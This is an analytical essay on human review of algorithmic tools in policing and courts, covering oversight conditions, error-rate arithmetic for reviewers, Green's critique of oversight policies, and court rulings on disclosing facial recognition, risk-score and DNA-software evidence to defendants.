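Interim guidance issued to the federal courts in July 2025 tells users to verify AI-generated content and warns against delegating core judicial functions. For state courts, NCSC's *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025) makes court staff and legal professionals fully responsible for verifying AI output. Under these principles, a person must be involved in each high-risk use, while for minimal-risk uses it is enough for someone to monitor the process and its results. In Washington's local courts, the DC Courts' *AI Internal Use Policy* lets supervisors require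 their teams to disclose when they have used AI to prepare court work. Such disclosure would help a judge decide which drafts to read most closely.

### Staff using general chatbots

An August 2024 complaint accused a Seattle police sergeant of using ChatGPT and other tools to help write internal reports. The sergeant admitted using AI but denied entering sensitive information. The department had cautioned officers about unsecured tools but had no AI policy of its own, according to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025).

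The Council on Criminal Justice's *General-Purpose AI Tools in Criminal Justice Settings* (2026) recommends that an agency's policy list the tasks for which staff may use a chatbot. The policy could allow routine letters and legal research but forbid recommendations about someone's liberty and evidence summaries that staff pass off as their own analysis. It should also generally bar staff from entering names, case details and sealed records into outside systems unless the agency has formally reviewed how the provider handles data.

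The responsible professional should review any AI-generated text in official work and disclose its use. The Council also wants a record of what the tool was used for, how the text was reviewed and who reviewed it. A supervisor would learn more from it than from Utah's certificate, because the record would show whether the reviewer compared the text with the full recording or only read it once for spelling. An agency would still depend on staff to report their chatbot use honestly, and those who skip the review have the most reason not to report it.

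## What a competent reviewer needs

A signature on a drafted report shows that someone had the chance to correct it, but not that they could have spotted a mistake or would have dared to change it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what else a reviewer needs. They take the purpose of the job to be reducing risk, and argue that a reviewer can do this only with:

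- causal power, meaning that some available action would really change the outcome
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and choose that action
- self-control, meaning the freedom and attention to make a decision and carry it through
- fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to do the job properly.

Philosophers also usually require power, knowledge and self-control before they hold someone morally responsible. If an agency gives its reviewers no way to change a result, it can't fairly blame them when the result is wrong. Reviewers seem to feel this too. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

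Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they treat it as something that makes the other conditions more likely. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, adapts the list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency largely repeats the condition about power, and the change leaves out attention, which matters to someone reviewing a thirtieth case in one afternoon. But the EDPS discusses time, training and expertise separately.

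### What an inspector could look for

Reviewers with formal authority to override a tool may not be free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's employment service sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. To check for this in a police station, an inspector could count how many attempted overrides took effect and how many a supervisor reversed.

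Reviewers also need enough time, which is easier to measure. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which are rulings for the creditor when the debtor does not respond. These are civil cases, but they show what happens when reviewers are rushed. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each file, or less than five seconds a page, because the average file has 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 judgments the court had granted. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, and 10 per cent should have been for a smaller sum.

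Reviewers also need evidence the tool did not use, such as Sam Carter's explanation for missing court, and they need to know how the tool usually fails. Someone checking a face match should know that blurred pictures lead the tool to return lookalikes, and someone checking a drafted report should know that the software leaves out whatever nobody said aloud.

A reviewer's motivation depends heavily on the employer. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients after comparing their tax records with the income they had reported. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many did not, partly because managers set targets for the number issued. The EDPS also describes a European Commission study in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one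 that was not. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Sterz and colleagues warn of a related conflict when the person checking the tool also uses it for another job. A detective who wants to solve a burglary has more reason to accept a face match than a colleague outside the investigation does.

| Condition | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Overrides that took effect | Supervisors routinely reverse them |
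| Information | Documents opened and people questioned | The reviewer saw only the tool's inputs |
| Attention | Minutes per case and length of shift | Less time than it takes to read the file |
| Ability to judge | Results on cases with known answers | The reviewer cannot name a common failure |
| Motivation | Appraisals and paperwork | Only people who override must explain themselves |

Sterz and colleagues expect people to pay more attention when they must account for their decisions, though they also see the danger, described earlier, of requiring a report only after an override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study, recommends stimulating work with real autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with approving hundreds of scores a day.

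### When review reduces errors

Even a reviewer who meets all these conditions will sometimes overturn a correct output. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no answer and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer overturns a share *d* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones. The errors left after review are the wrong answers the reviewer missed, *e*(1 − *d*), and the right answers the reviewer spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*:

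final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases (*e* = 0.10). A reviewer who catches half of the wrong answers (*d* = 0.5) corrects 50. If the same reviewer overturns 5 per cent of the 900 right answers (*f* = 0.05), that adds 45 errors, and the error rate falls from 10 to 9.5 per cent. If *f* is 0.10, the reviewer adds 90 errors, and the error rate rises to 14 per cent.

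Review reduces errors only when the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil, which means that *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives:

*d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

To improve on a tool that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. If the tool is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 2.3, but if it is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 49. A more accurate tool is therefore harder for a reviewer to improve on. People also become less vigilant when errors are rare, so *d* may fall as the tool improves, even though the reviewer then needs a higher *d*.

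Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will not necessarily help, because they may overturn more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat finding a tool's mistakes as signal detection, the problem of telling a signal from noise. In those terms, *d* is the hit rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, and a reviewer needs better cues to raise *d* without raising *f*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists obstacles to noticing cues, such as badly designed screens, too little time and poor training.

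#### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. Suppose the reviewer with *f* = 0.10 is a judge who uses all 140 overrides to release people the tool would have detained. Of these people, 50 return to court and 90 do not. Total errors have risen, but the judge has still done more good than harm if a needless detention is more than 1.8 times as bad as a missed court date (90 ÷ 50).

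The values of *d* and *f* can also change. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to scores as more cases have them, and less as more cases are scored high risk. The model is theoretical, but if it is right, a pilot that shows judges scores in half of cases may not predict how they will behave once every case has a score.

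Finally, the formula assumes that someone can find out which answers were right. That is realistic for a face match if the police later establish who the offender was, but much less so for a sentence, which also depends on what the offender deserves. A low error rate also does not show that anyone listened to the defendant or gave reasons.

### Experiments on helping reviewers

Most experiments on improving review have used students, doctors or members of the public, rather than working police officers and judges. Their results are useful for choosing what to try in a police station or court, but are weak evidence that it will work there.

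#### Explanations and cited evidence

A plausible explanation of a tool's output can make people more likely to trust bad advice. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation.

Evidence seems to work better when the reviewer can check it. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that decides whether a debt case meets each of seven legal requirements and links its answer to quotations or tables in the court file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, after 80 minutes of training. Students with the assistant were 6 per cent more accurate and about 26 per cent faster on the average requirement. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some where unaided students reached the right answer.

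The students alone were less accurate than the assistant on all seven requirements, but students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of them. For the debtor's address, for example, the assistant alone was wrong 11 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for students using it. On the remaining requirement, review raised the error rate from 7 to 9 per cent. The improvements were not statistically significant, so they show that review can improve on a better-performing tool, but not that it reliably will.

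The experiment also suggests that time and a checklist help even without software. The unaided students had up to ten minutes per case and a list of requirements, and they rejected 73 per cent of cases with the most serious defects. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects this serious. The comparison is rough because the students reviewed a different mix of cases and knew they were in a study. Still, a court could try longer reviews and a checklist before buying software.

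Citing evidence for a prediction is harder. A judge can check whether Carter missed two court dates, but no document will show whether he will miss a third. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a different kind of explanation in simulated parole decisions and found that it improved fairness. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which has the same weakness as judging reviewers by their override rates.

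#### Judging first

A judge who sees a high risk score first can anchor on it and notice mainly the facts that support it. One remedy is to make the judge record a provisional decision before seeing the score. Experiments with members of the public suggest that this helps somewhat, though Sterz and colleagues note that it makes people like the system less.

The provisional decision would also help an agency measure the tool's influence. If a judge writes "release" and changes it to "detain" after seeing the score, the agency can see the score's effect in the record. But a rushed judge may write anything as the provisional decision. A judge who has committed to an answer may also ignore good advice, which would be a real drawback in courts where judges already override tools often and badly.

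#### Planted cases and training

Airport security software sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends this to keep reviewers alert. Police could similarly place face matches with known answers among an operator's real searches, provided the system removes them before anyone acts on them.

This is also the most direct way to measure *d* and *f*, but it takes many cases. If an operator catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly lie between 27 and 73 per cent. To distinguish an *f* of 0.05 from 0.10, the agency would need about 200 correct planted matches. A small force would have to combine results from several operators or collect them over many months.

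Planted cases can also serve as training. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system fail during training were less prone to automation bias afterwards. Training does not eliminate the bias. In the face-matching tests described earlier, specially trained examiners did much better than passport officers, which is encouraging. But those tests compared existing groups, so some of the difference may come from who becomes an examiner rather than from the training.

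#### Second reviewers

Adding a second reviewer can reduce or increase errors, depending on how the agency combines the two reviewers' decisions. The table uses the same tool (*e* = 0.10) and two reviewers, each with *d* = 0.5, who make mistakes independently.

| Who can overturn the tool | Errors if *f* = 0.05 | Errors if *f* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 10% |
| One reviewer | 9.5% | 14% |
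| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| Two reviewers, either one alone | 11.3% | 19.6% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before overriding the tool works best here because it prevents most mistaken overrides, even though the pair catches only a quarter of the tool's errors. The EU's two-person rule for face matches instead lets either reviewer reject a match. That can still be the better rule, because wrongly rejecting a match loses a lead, while wrongly accepting one can put an innocent person in jail.

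The European Data Protection Supervisor suggests keeping two reviewers independent by having them decide at the same time without seeing each other's answers. This does not protect their independence if both work for a police force that wants more arrests.

### Green's argument against relying on review

Even the best of these remedies leaves many mistakes in place, and governments rarely test them before relying on review. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" for a person's judgment at the moment a tool produces an output, which is human review. His argument runs as follows:

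1. People cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them.
2. The policies therefore make flawed tools look safe, and shift the blame for harm onto front-line staff.
3. Institutions should instead have to justify a tool in public before they use it.

#### Can people do the job?

Green cites evidence that people both accept bad outputs and reject good ones. In London, for example, police officers judged early live facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Green also cites an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. An organisation installs a machine because it does a job better than a person, then asks that person to check whether the machine is doing it well.

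Review can still work despite this irony, because a reviewer who is worse than the tool overall can catch particular mistakes, as the law students did. Carter's judge only has to find out that Carter was in a cell on the day he missed court, and leave most of the tool's other answers alone. The judge can do this without predicting missed court dates better than a checklist does.

Human reviewers have also caught errors outside the laboratory. Green himself cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and point to other cases where operators caught a system's mistakes. In the court studies described earlier, most judges' overrides made predictions worse, but a small group of judges predicted better than the tool.

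Green's premise therefore overstates the limits of human reviewers, but it is still a good reason for a government not to assume that its reviewers are effective. Few agencies know their reviewers' *d* and *f*, and a rule that only requires a reviewer to be present gives them no reason to find out.

#### Does review make bad tools look safe?

Green's best example comes from Detroit, where facial recognition led police to arrest the wrong man. The companies behind the software blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had also said that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

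No realistic review could make such a tool safe to rely on. Suppose the software returns 1,000 matches, of which 960 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The reviewer has then accepted 96 wrong matches and 40 right ones, so about 7 in 10 of the people who become suspects are innocent, even though the wrongly accepted matches are only 9.6 per cent of all those reviewed. The decision to use the software did far more to cause those errors than any one investigator did.

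Green finds the same pattern in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. This is a fair criticism of the court's reasoning about Loomis's sentence, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because a score can reasonably decide a close case without determining most sentences.

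In these examples, officials used human review to defend tools after the event, but the examples do not show that those officials would have rejected the tools without the promise of a human check. A law can also require testing as well as review, as the EU AI Act does. The danger is greatest when an agency responds to evidence of a defect by pointing to a reviewer whose performance it has never measured, as the Home Office did with the bias in its face search software.

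Green adds that perfect review would not justify using a tool that is unjust even when accurate. For someone who thinks mass face scanning is wrong in itself, a careful operator only makes the practice harder to oppose. That objection depends on a moral judgment about surveillance, which experiments on reviewers cannot settle.

### Public approval and its weaknesses

Green would keep the human reviewer but require agencies to publish a report before adopting a tool, explaining why the tool suits the decision and giving evidence that staff can review it well. Some uses would be prohibited regardless of the report. For the rest, the agency would consider how trustworthy the tool has proved in testing and how much discretion the decision needs. It could let a trustworthy tool largely take over decisions that need little discretion, but could not use an untrustworthy tool for decisions that need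 a lot. In other cases, people would decide without the tool unless rigorous research showed that it helped.

Bail decisions require a lot of discretion because a judge has to weigh a person's liberty against a risk to others. Even a well-validated score would therefore have to improve judges' decisions before a court could adopt it. The Public Safety Assessment would probably have failed that test, based on the results of its trial in Dane County.

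The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public, who are cheap and quick to recruit, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. A democratic body would then have to approve the report. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission, after a public meeting, to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a process in which the agency publishes its proposal and has to respond to public comments. The EDPS also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment.

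This would have put useful pressure on the British police, whose chiefs dropped a safer threshold for face searches without telling the public. But the agency that wants the tool would write the report, and a city council may have nobody who can spot a weak experiment. Councillors also answer to voters who fear burglary more than wrongful arrest, and the people most likely to be misidentified may be a small minority of those voters. A vote could then make a bad tool look even more legitimate than a reviewer's signature would.

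*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between testing oversight with checklists, which are simple but may not work, and running experiments in many settings, which takes a lot of resources. Green's report could become another formality if small agencies only have the resources for a checklist, but requiring experiments may lead them to give up tools that would have helped.

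That last drawback matters because Green puts the burden of proof on the tool and not on existing practice. Unaided magistrates in Texas often disagreed about similar defendants, yet they could decide cases without anyone first publishing a report. Green replies that rejecting a tool does not mean accepting the status quo, since a court can try other reforms. A stricter test for the tool is also reasonable because one bad threshold can affect every defendant in a county, not just those who appear before one bad magistrate. But the council should see how the current decision-makers perform on the same cases, because otherwise it could reject a tool for errors that its own judges make more often.

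The council could also require, as a condition of its approval, that reviewers have the time to hear a defendant's explanation and the power to act on it.

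## Whether the accused can contest the result

Suppose Sam Carter's judge has plenty of time and full authority to override a risk score. Carter can ask the judge to override it, but he can't make the judge investigate his objection, and a judge who accepts the score may not have to explain why. Carter also can't object to a mistake he hasn't seen. If a clerk has added another man's conviction to his file and Carter doesn't know, the judge sees a high score that the record supports and has no reason to override it.

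Contestability therefore depends on what other people owe Carter, from telling him about the tool to correcting the mistake.

### What a challenge needs

To contest a result, the accused first has to learn that officials used a tool. A score printed in a pre-sentence report is easy to see, but when a face search leads to a photo line-up, the accused can learn of the line-up and not the search. New Jersey police charged Francisco Arteaga with a 2019 robbery after a face search, which his lawyers described as the first known and disclosed use of the technology in the state. The state attorney general's office did not track how many agencies used the technology, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

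Carter then needs the tool's inputs and output. For a bail score, these are the facts the tool counted and the court record behind each one. For a face search, they are the picture the police submitted, any edits the police made to it, and the list of candidates the search returned. For a machine-drafted report, they include the first draft, which some departments never kept. This material is usually easy to hand over, and Carter can often spot an error in it himself.

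Error rates would help the accused show how much weight the output deserves. He needs figures for the threshold in use, for people like him and for pictures like his, and these may not exist if nobody has tested the tool locally. Even published figures are hard to use when the police keep their threshold secret, as they do in Britain.

To argue that a tool counts the wrong things, Carter needs access to the weights or code that turn facts into a result. He may also need an expert to interpret them. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court required states to provide a psychiatrist for poor defendants whose sanity was seriously in question. Many courts have extended the principle to other experts, but the defendant generally has to show why he needs one. That can be difficult before his lawyer has seen the material, and the lawyer may need an expert to know what to request.

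The person who hears the challenge must be willing and able to act on it. Robert Dillon says the Florida investigator heard his objections and dismissed them. The remedy must also come in time. Alain Vizcay Osorio can now sue the detective who had him arrested, but he has already been to jail.

Contesting a wrong entry in a criminal record may require only some of these seven things, while contesting the tool may require them all. If each were available in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all seven would be available in only 21 per cent (0.8⁷). But the gaps probably occur together, in poor or hurried courts. More than 21 per cent of defendants would then have all seven, but others would have almost none.

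### Arteaga's disclosure ruling and guilty plea

After the robbery, New Jersey analysts searched for the gunman's face, found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. The detectives instead sent their footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective chose a still, ran a search and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked him from photo line-ups. One had not been there during the robbery but thought she had seen the robber when he visited the shop earlier.

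Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, ranging from the software's name to its source code. Prosecutors supplied two, the matched photograph and the top of the candidate list, with their scores. The trial judge refused the rest, partly because the New York police held it. She also reasoned that the witnesses, not the software, had provided the grounds for arrest.

The state's Appellate Division reversed the trial judge's decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). It treated the New York police as part of the prosecution team because they had run the search at New Jersey's request. It ruled that prosecutors had to obtain the material because the technology was new and untested, and its errors might clear the defendant. The judges also noted that if the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses could not have chosen the right one from the line-up. They still found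 that the procedure was not flawed enough to exclude the identifications from evidence.

Arteaga never got the material. Prosecutors said they couldn't provide it, largely because the search had taken place in another state. After nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. He told New Jersey Monitor that another prisoner had said to him, "Because of your case, I'm going home!" But Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office said prosecutors were still telling defence lawyers to subpoena the information themselves.

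Most criminal cases end in a guilty plea. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Missouri v. Frye* (2012) that guilty pleas produced 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state ones. Many of these defendants are guilty and get a shorter sentence for pleading. But a plea usually ends any challenge to the tool before anyone has tested it, so a lack of successful challenges is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. Detention adds to the pressure to plead, since a defendant who can go home today by pleading guilty may otherwise wait months in detention for a ruling on disclosure.

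#### How Miles limited the ruling

New Jersey's highest court returned to the question in June 2026. An informant who had not seen a fatal shooting in Jersey City recognized a man in footage from nearby and gave police his nickname and Instagram username. Police ran searches using his profile picture. One search ranked Tybear Miles eighth out of ten candidates, and in another the top five results were all pictures of him. His sister and former girlfriend later identified him in images from about 90 minutes before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

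Miles asked for the same 13 items as Arteaga, and the trial judge ordered the prosecution to supply them all. Justice Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, rejected using the list as a checklist. The table compares the main items.

| Item | Arteaga | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Software name, maker and version | Granted | Granted |
| Error rates | Granted | Granted, including public documentation |
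| Original and edited search pictures | Granted | Granted |
| Candidate list and scores | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
| Information about the database | Granted | Granted |
| Analyst's report and qualifications | Granted | Granted |
| Source code | Granted | Refused for now |

The state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), had told the court that the search played "only a minimal role" in the case. Lerer (2025), in the public defender's brief, argued that a trial could not be fair without any information about the technology. The court largely accepted the defence argument on basic facts, which it said would in most cases be "the minimum necessary to safeguard a defendant's right to a fair trial". EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) reads the ruling as requiring prosecutors to disclose any use of a face search, which would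 also deal with the problem of notice.

Miles must now show a "particularized need" to get the source code. Arteaga had a detailed statement from an expert, while Miles had none, and Miles's lawyer admitted not knowing whether the code would help. This requirement is reasonable for most face searches. A blurred picture or a better-ranked candidate is easier to explain to a jury than thousands of lines of code, and Miles can get both. The requirement is harder to justify if the defence can't afford the expert it needs to show why the code matters.

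Basic disclosure also depends on good records. The New Jersey State Police found no record of a search request in the case, so it is unclear where Miles's results came from. The court left the trial judge to choose a remedy if the prosecution fails to supply the required material. Excluding the evidence that followed from the search would give prosecutors a strong reason to keep better records, but the ruling does not require exclusion.

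### Risk scores in Loomis and Ewert

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting itself. After the judge sentenced him to six years in prison, he challenged his COMPAS score and asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the tool's secret weights prevented him from checking the score's accuracy, that the score described groups rather than him, and that the tool improperly considered his gender.

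The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he had seen the score and the answers behind it, and could check those answers against his own history. Checking them would have revealed any conviction wrongly attributed to him, but not whether the tool gave too much weight to his age.

Instead of access, the court ordered restrictions and warnings. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Each report that includes a score must warn the judge that:

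- the company keeps the weights secret
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin offenders
- some studies have questioned whether it wrongly rates minority offenders as higher risk
- agencies must keep monitoring and updating such tools.

These warnings might make a judge more cautious, but a judge can't tell from them whether a particular score is too high or by how much. Loomis couldn't supply that information either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem.

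Canada's Supreme Court treated a lack of validation differently in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The results could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole. Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous people, and asked the courts to stop the service from relying on them.

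The court declared that the service had breached a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate, but it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The service had known about the concern since 2000 and had not done the research needed to resolve it. Ewert won because the service had kept using the tools without properly checking them for people like him. He did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong or obtain any source code.

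The ruling in Ewert's case is more useful to defendants than *Loomis* in one respect, because it makes the agency responsible for validating its tools. But Ewert did not get new scores or an order banning the tools. The court, ruling 18 years after the concern first arose, said the correctional service would at least have to study whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and might have to stop using some of them depending on the results.

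### Source code and DNA evidence

The most detailed rulings on secret software concern DNA. When several people have touched a gun, ordinary analysis may be unable to separate their DNA. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix model the mixture and report a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the same results if an unrelated person did

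In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), prosecutors used TrueAllele to link a murder defendant to a revolver and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code and its development and testing records so they could challenge the program at a pretrial hearing. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, offered a supervised inspection in which the expert could take only handwritten notes, under video surveillance, and would owe $1 million for any breach of the company's terms.

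The company's founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years of full-time work to read all 170,000 lines of code. He meant this as a reason not to demand the code, but the Appellate Division took it as a sign that viewing the code on a supervised screen would not be enough, since the defence expert also wanted to run and test the program.

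The court ordered access under a protective order, which lets experts examine secret material but punishes them for disclosing it. A defendant has to show a particular need. Judges consider expert support for the request, how specific the request is, how to protect the company's property, and anything else relevant to the case. Fasciale wrote this opinion five years before he applied the same test in Miles's case.

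New York's highest court reached the opposite result a year later in *People v Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022). John Wakefield had asked for TrueAllele's code both for the reliability hearing and to confront the evidence against him at trial. The court held that about 25 validation studies and wide scientific acceptance were enough to admit the evidence, and that the trial judge did not err in refusing him the code. Wakefield could cross-examine Perlin, though he called no expert of his own at the reliability hearing. Three judges wrote separately that access under a protective order remained an open question, according to New York Appellate Digest's *The DNA Evidence Generated by the TrueAllele Casework System Was Properly Admitted* (2022).

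The *Wakefield* opinion also shows why a challenge needs a decision-maker who understands the output. It says one result meant that Wakefield was 5.88 billion times more likely than an unrelated person to have contributed to the sample, but a likelihood ratio compares how well each explanation fits the DNA results, not how probable each explanation is. Suppose 10,001 people, including the defendant, are equally likely before testing to have left a sample, and the ratio for him is 1,000. The odds that he left it are then 1,000 to 10,000, a probability of about 9 per cent. The mistake matters less when the ratio is in the billions, but when the ratio is small it could make weak evidence look conclusive.

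#### Later rulings on DNA software

In March 2026, a federal appeals court accepted evidence from TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program whose code is hidden, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026). Anderson had challenged the DNA evidence, which linked him to a handgun. The judges thought the hidden code might affect how much weight a jury gave the evidence but was no reason to exclude it, according to Mehta's *Third Circuit Gives Black-Box Forensics the Green Light*. They also rejected his request to test the code because they considered the independent testing sufficient, National Law Review reports. No jury weighed the evidence because Anderson had pleaded guilty, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*.

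Greater access does not guarantee a successful challenge. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, a murder case, the judge admitted STRmix evidence after 12 days of hearings (Lemieux, 2025). None of the defence's computer scientists had completed for the hearing the comprehensive software review they called essential, and the defence maintained that its review of the source code had been limited. Even a defendant with a team of public defenders and five experts may not be able to examine a complex program fully.

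Defendants can also win by challenging how a laboratory applied its methods. In 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence after a two-day hearing, according to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*. Six biological relatives had used the same comforter, which made the analysis unusually complex. The judge found gaps in the laboratory's ability to handle such a case, and the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed. The government appealed.

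### Do companies need to keep their methods secret?

Companies argue that disclosing their code would let rivals copy their work. Perlin said at least ten other groups had developed similar software. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett, Jonathan Ferrara, and William Conyers* (2020), the trial judge who first refused Pickett's request accepted a second argument, that testing a program, rather than reading its code, shows whether it works. Police laboratories use TrueAllele without seeing the code. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than 50 rulings that admitted its evidence, and says higher courts upheld its reliability in all nine appeals on that question.

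Protective orders address much of the concern about competition. The Appellate Division noted that a federal court in California, which handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes, has a model order for sharing source code that includes no automatic fine. A court could also exclude experts who work for a competitor. According to Forensic Magazine, Cybergenetics had let defence experts review its code in the past, so the dispute was often about the conditions of review rather than whether to allow it.

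The argument for testing is stronger. Testers can run a program on DNA mixtures whose contributors they know and count its mistakes. The Pickett court acknowledged that testing, not code review, first uncovered the known errors in STRmix. STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case had misrepresented its software. However, a code review was crucial in exposing faults in FST, a New York City program, after prosecutors had used its results in many cases. The city has since stopped using it.

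Testing is also more convincing when someone other than the vendor does it. Of the seven peer-reviewed TrueAllele studies that the Pickett court examined, Perlin had written or co-written six and advised on the seventh. Most defendants will probably gain more from thorough tests by outsiders, using the same version on similar mixtures, than from reading the code. Without such tests, access to the code is one of the few ways to find a serious fault.

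Neither testing nor a protective order does much for someone with a wrong bail score. Independent tests can show that a tool ranks most people fairly well and still leave one defendant unable to find out why her score was high. The law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that governments should use interpretable tools, whose workings people can follow, unless they can justify something else. Their argument has three steps:

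1. People often assume that an opaque tool is more accurate.
2. In criminal justice, interpretable tools can usually perform about as well.
3. The government therefore has little to gain from an opaque tool, while the accused loses the ability to challenge it.

Rudin and other researchers tested the second step on the COMPAS data with a set of simple rules, which were about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Carter, who is 23, could find in seconds which rule applied to him and dispute the number of earlier offences recorded against him.

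Garrett and Rudin's case for interpretable tools is very strong for risk scores, where published checklists such as the Public Safety Assessment are already in use. Nobody can change their age or past convictions to get a better score, so companies have little reason to worry that defendants would manipulate a public checklist. The case is harder to make for face searches and DNA mixtures. Garrett and Rudin think researchers can build interpretable tools there too, but police and laboratories mostly rely on methods that a defendant can't work through by hand. Courts will still need independent tests and protective orders for those methods.

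### What European law adds

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to an explanation they can understand and use of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer asked the credit agency how it had reached the result.

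The court suggested that the agency might explain how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it has to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Austria could not let trade secrets override the right of access as a general rule.

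This would suit someone challenging a risk score, who often wants to know which entry changed the result. But the ruling interprets the GDPR, and suspects have a weaker right of access under the Law Enforcement Directive, which lets them ask for their data but gives them no right to information about the logic of an automated decision. National laws may also delay or refuse access to protect an investigation. A suspect can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf, but the authority may tell them little more than that it has done so.

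In its ruling on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice held that passengers must be able to understand how the screening criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. If they do, the judge must be able to examine both, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. A directive on criminal proceedings gives the defence access to the material evidence that the authorities hold. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that this includes the candidate list from a face search, although the directive doesn't mention software.

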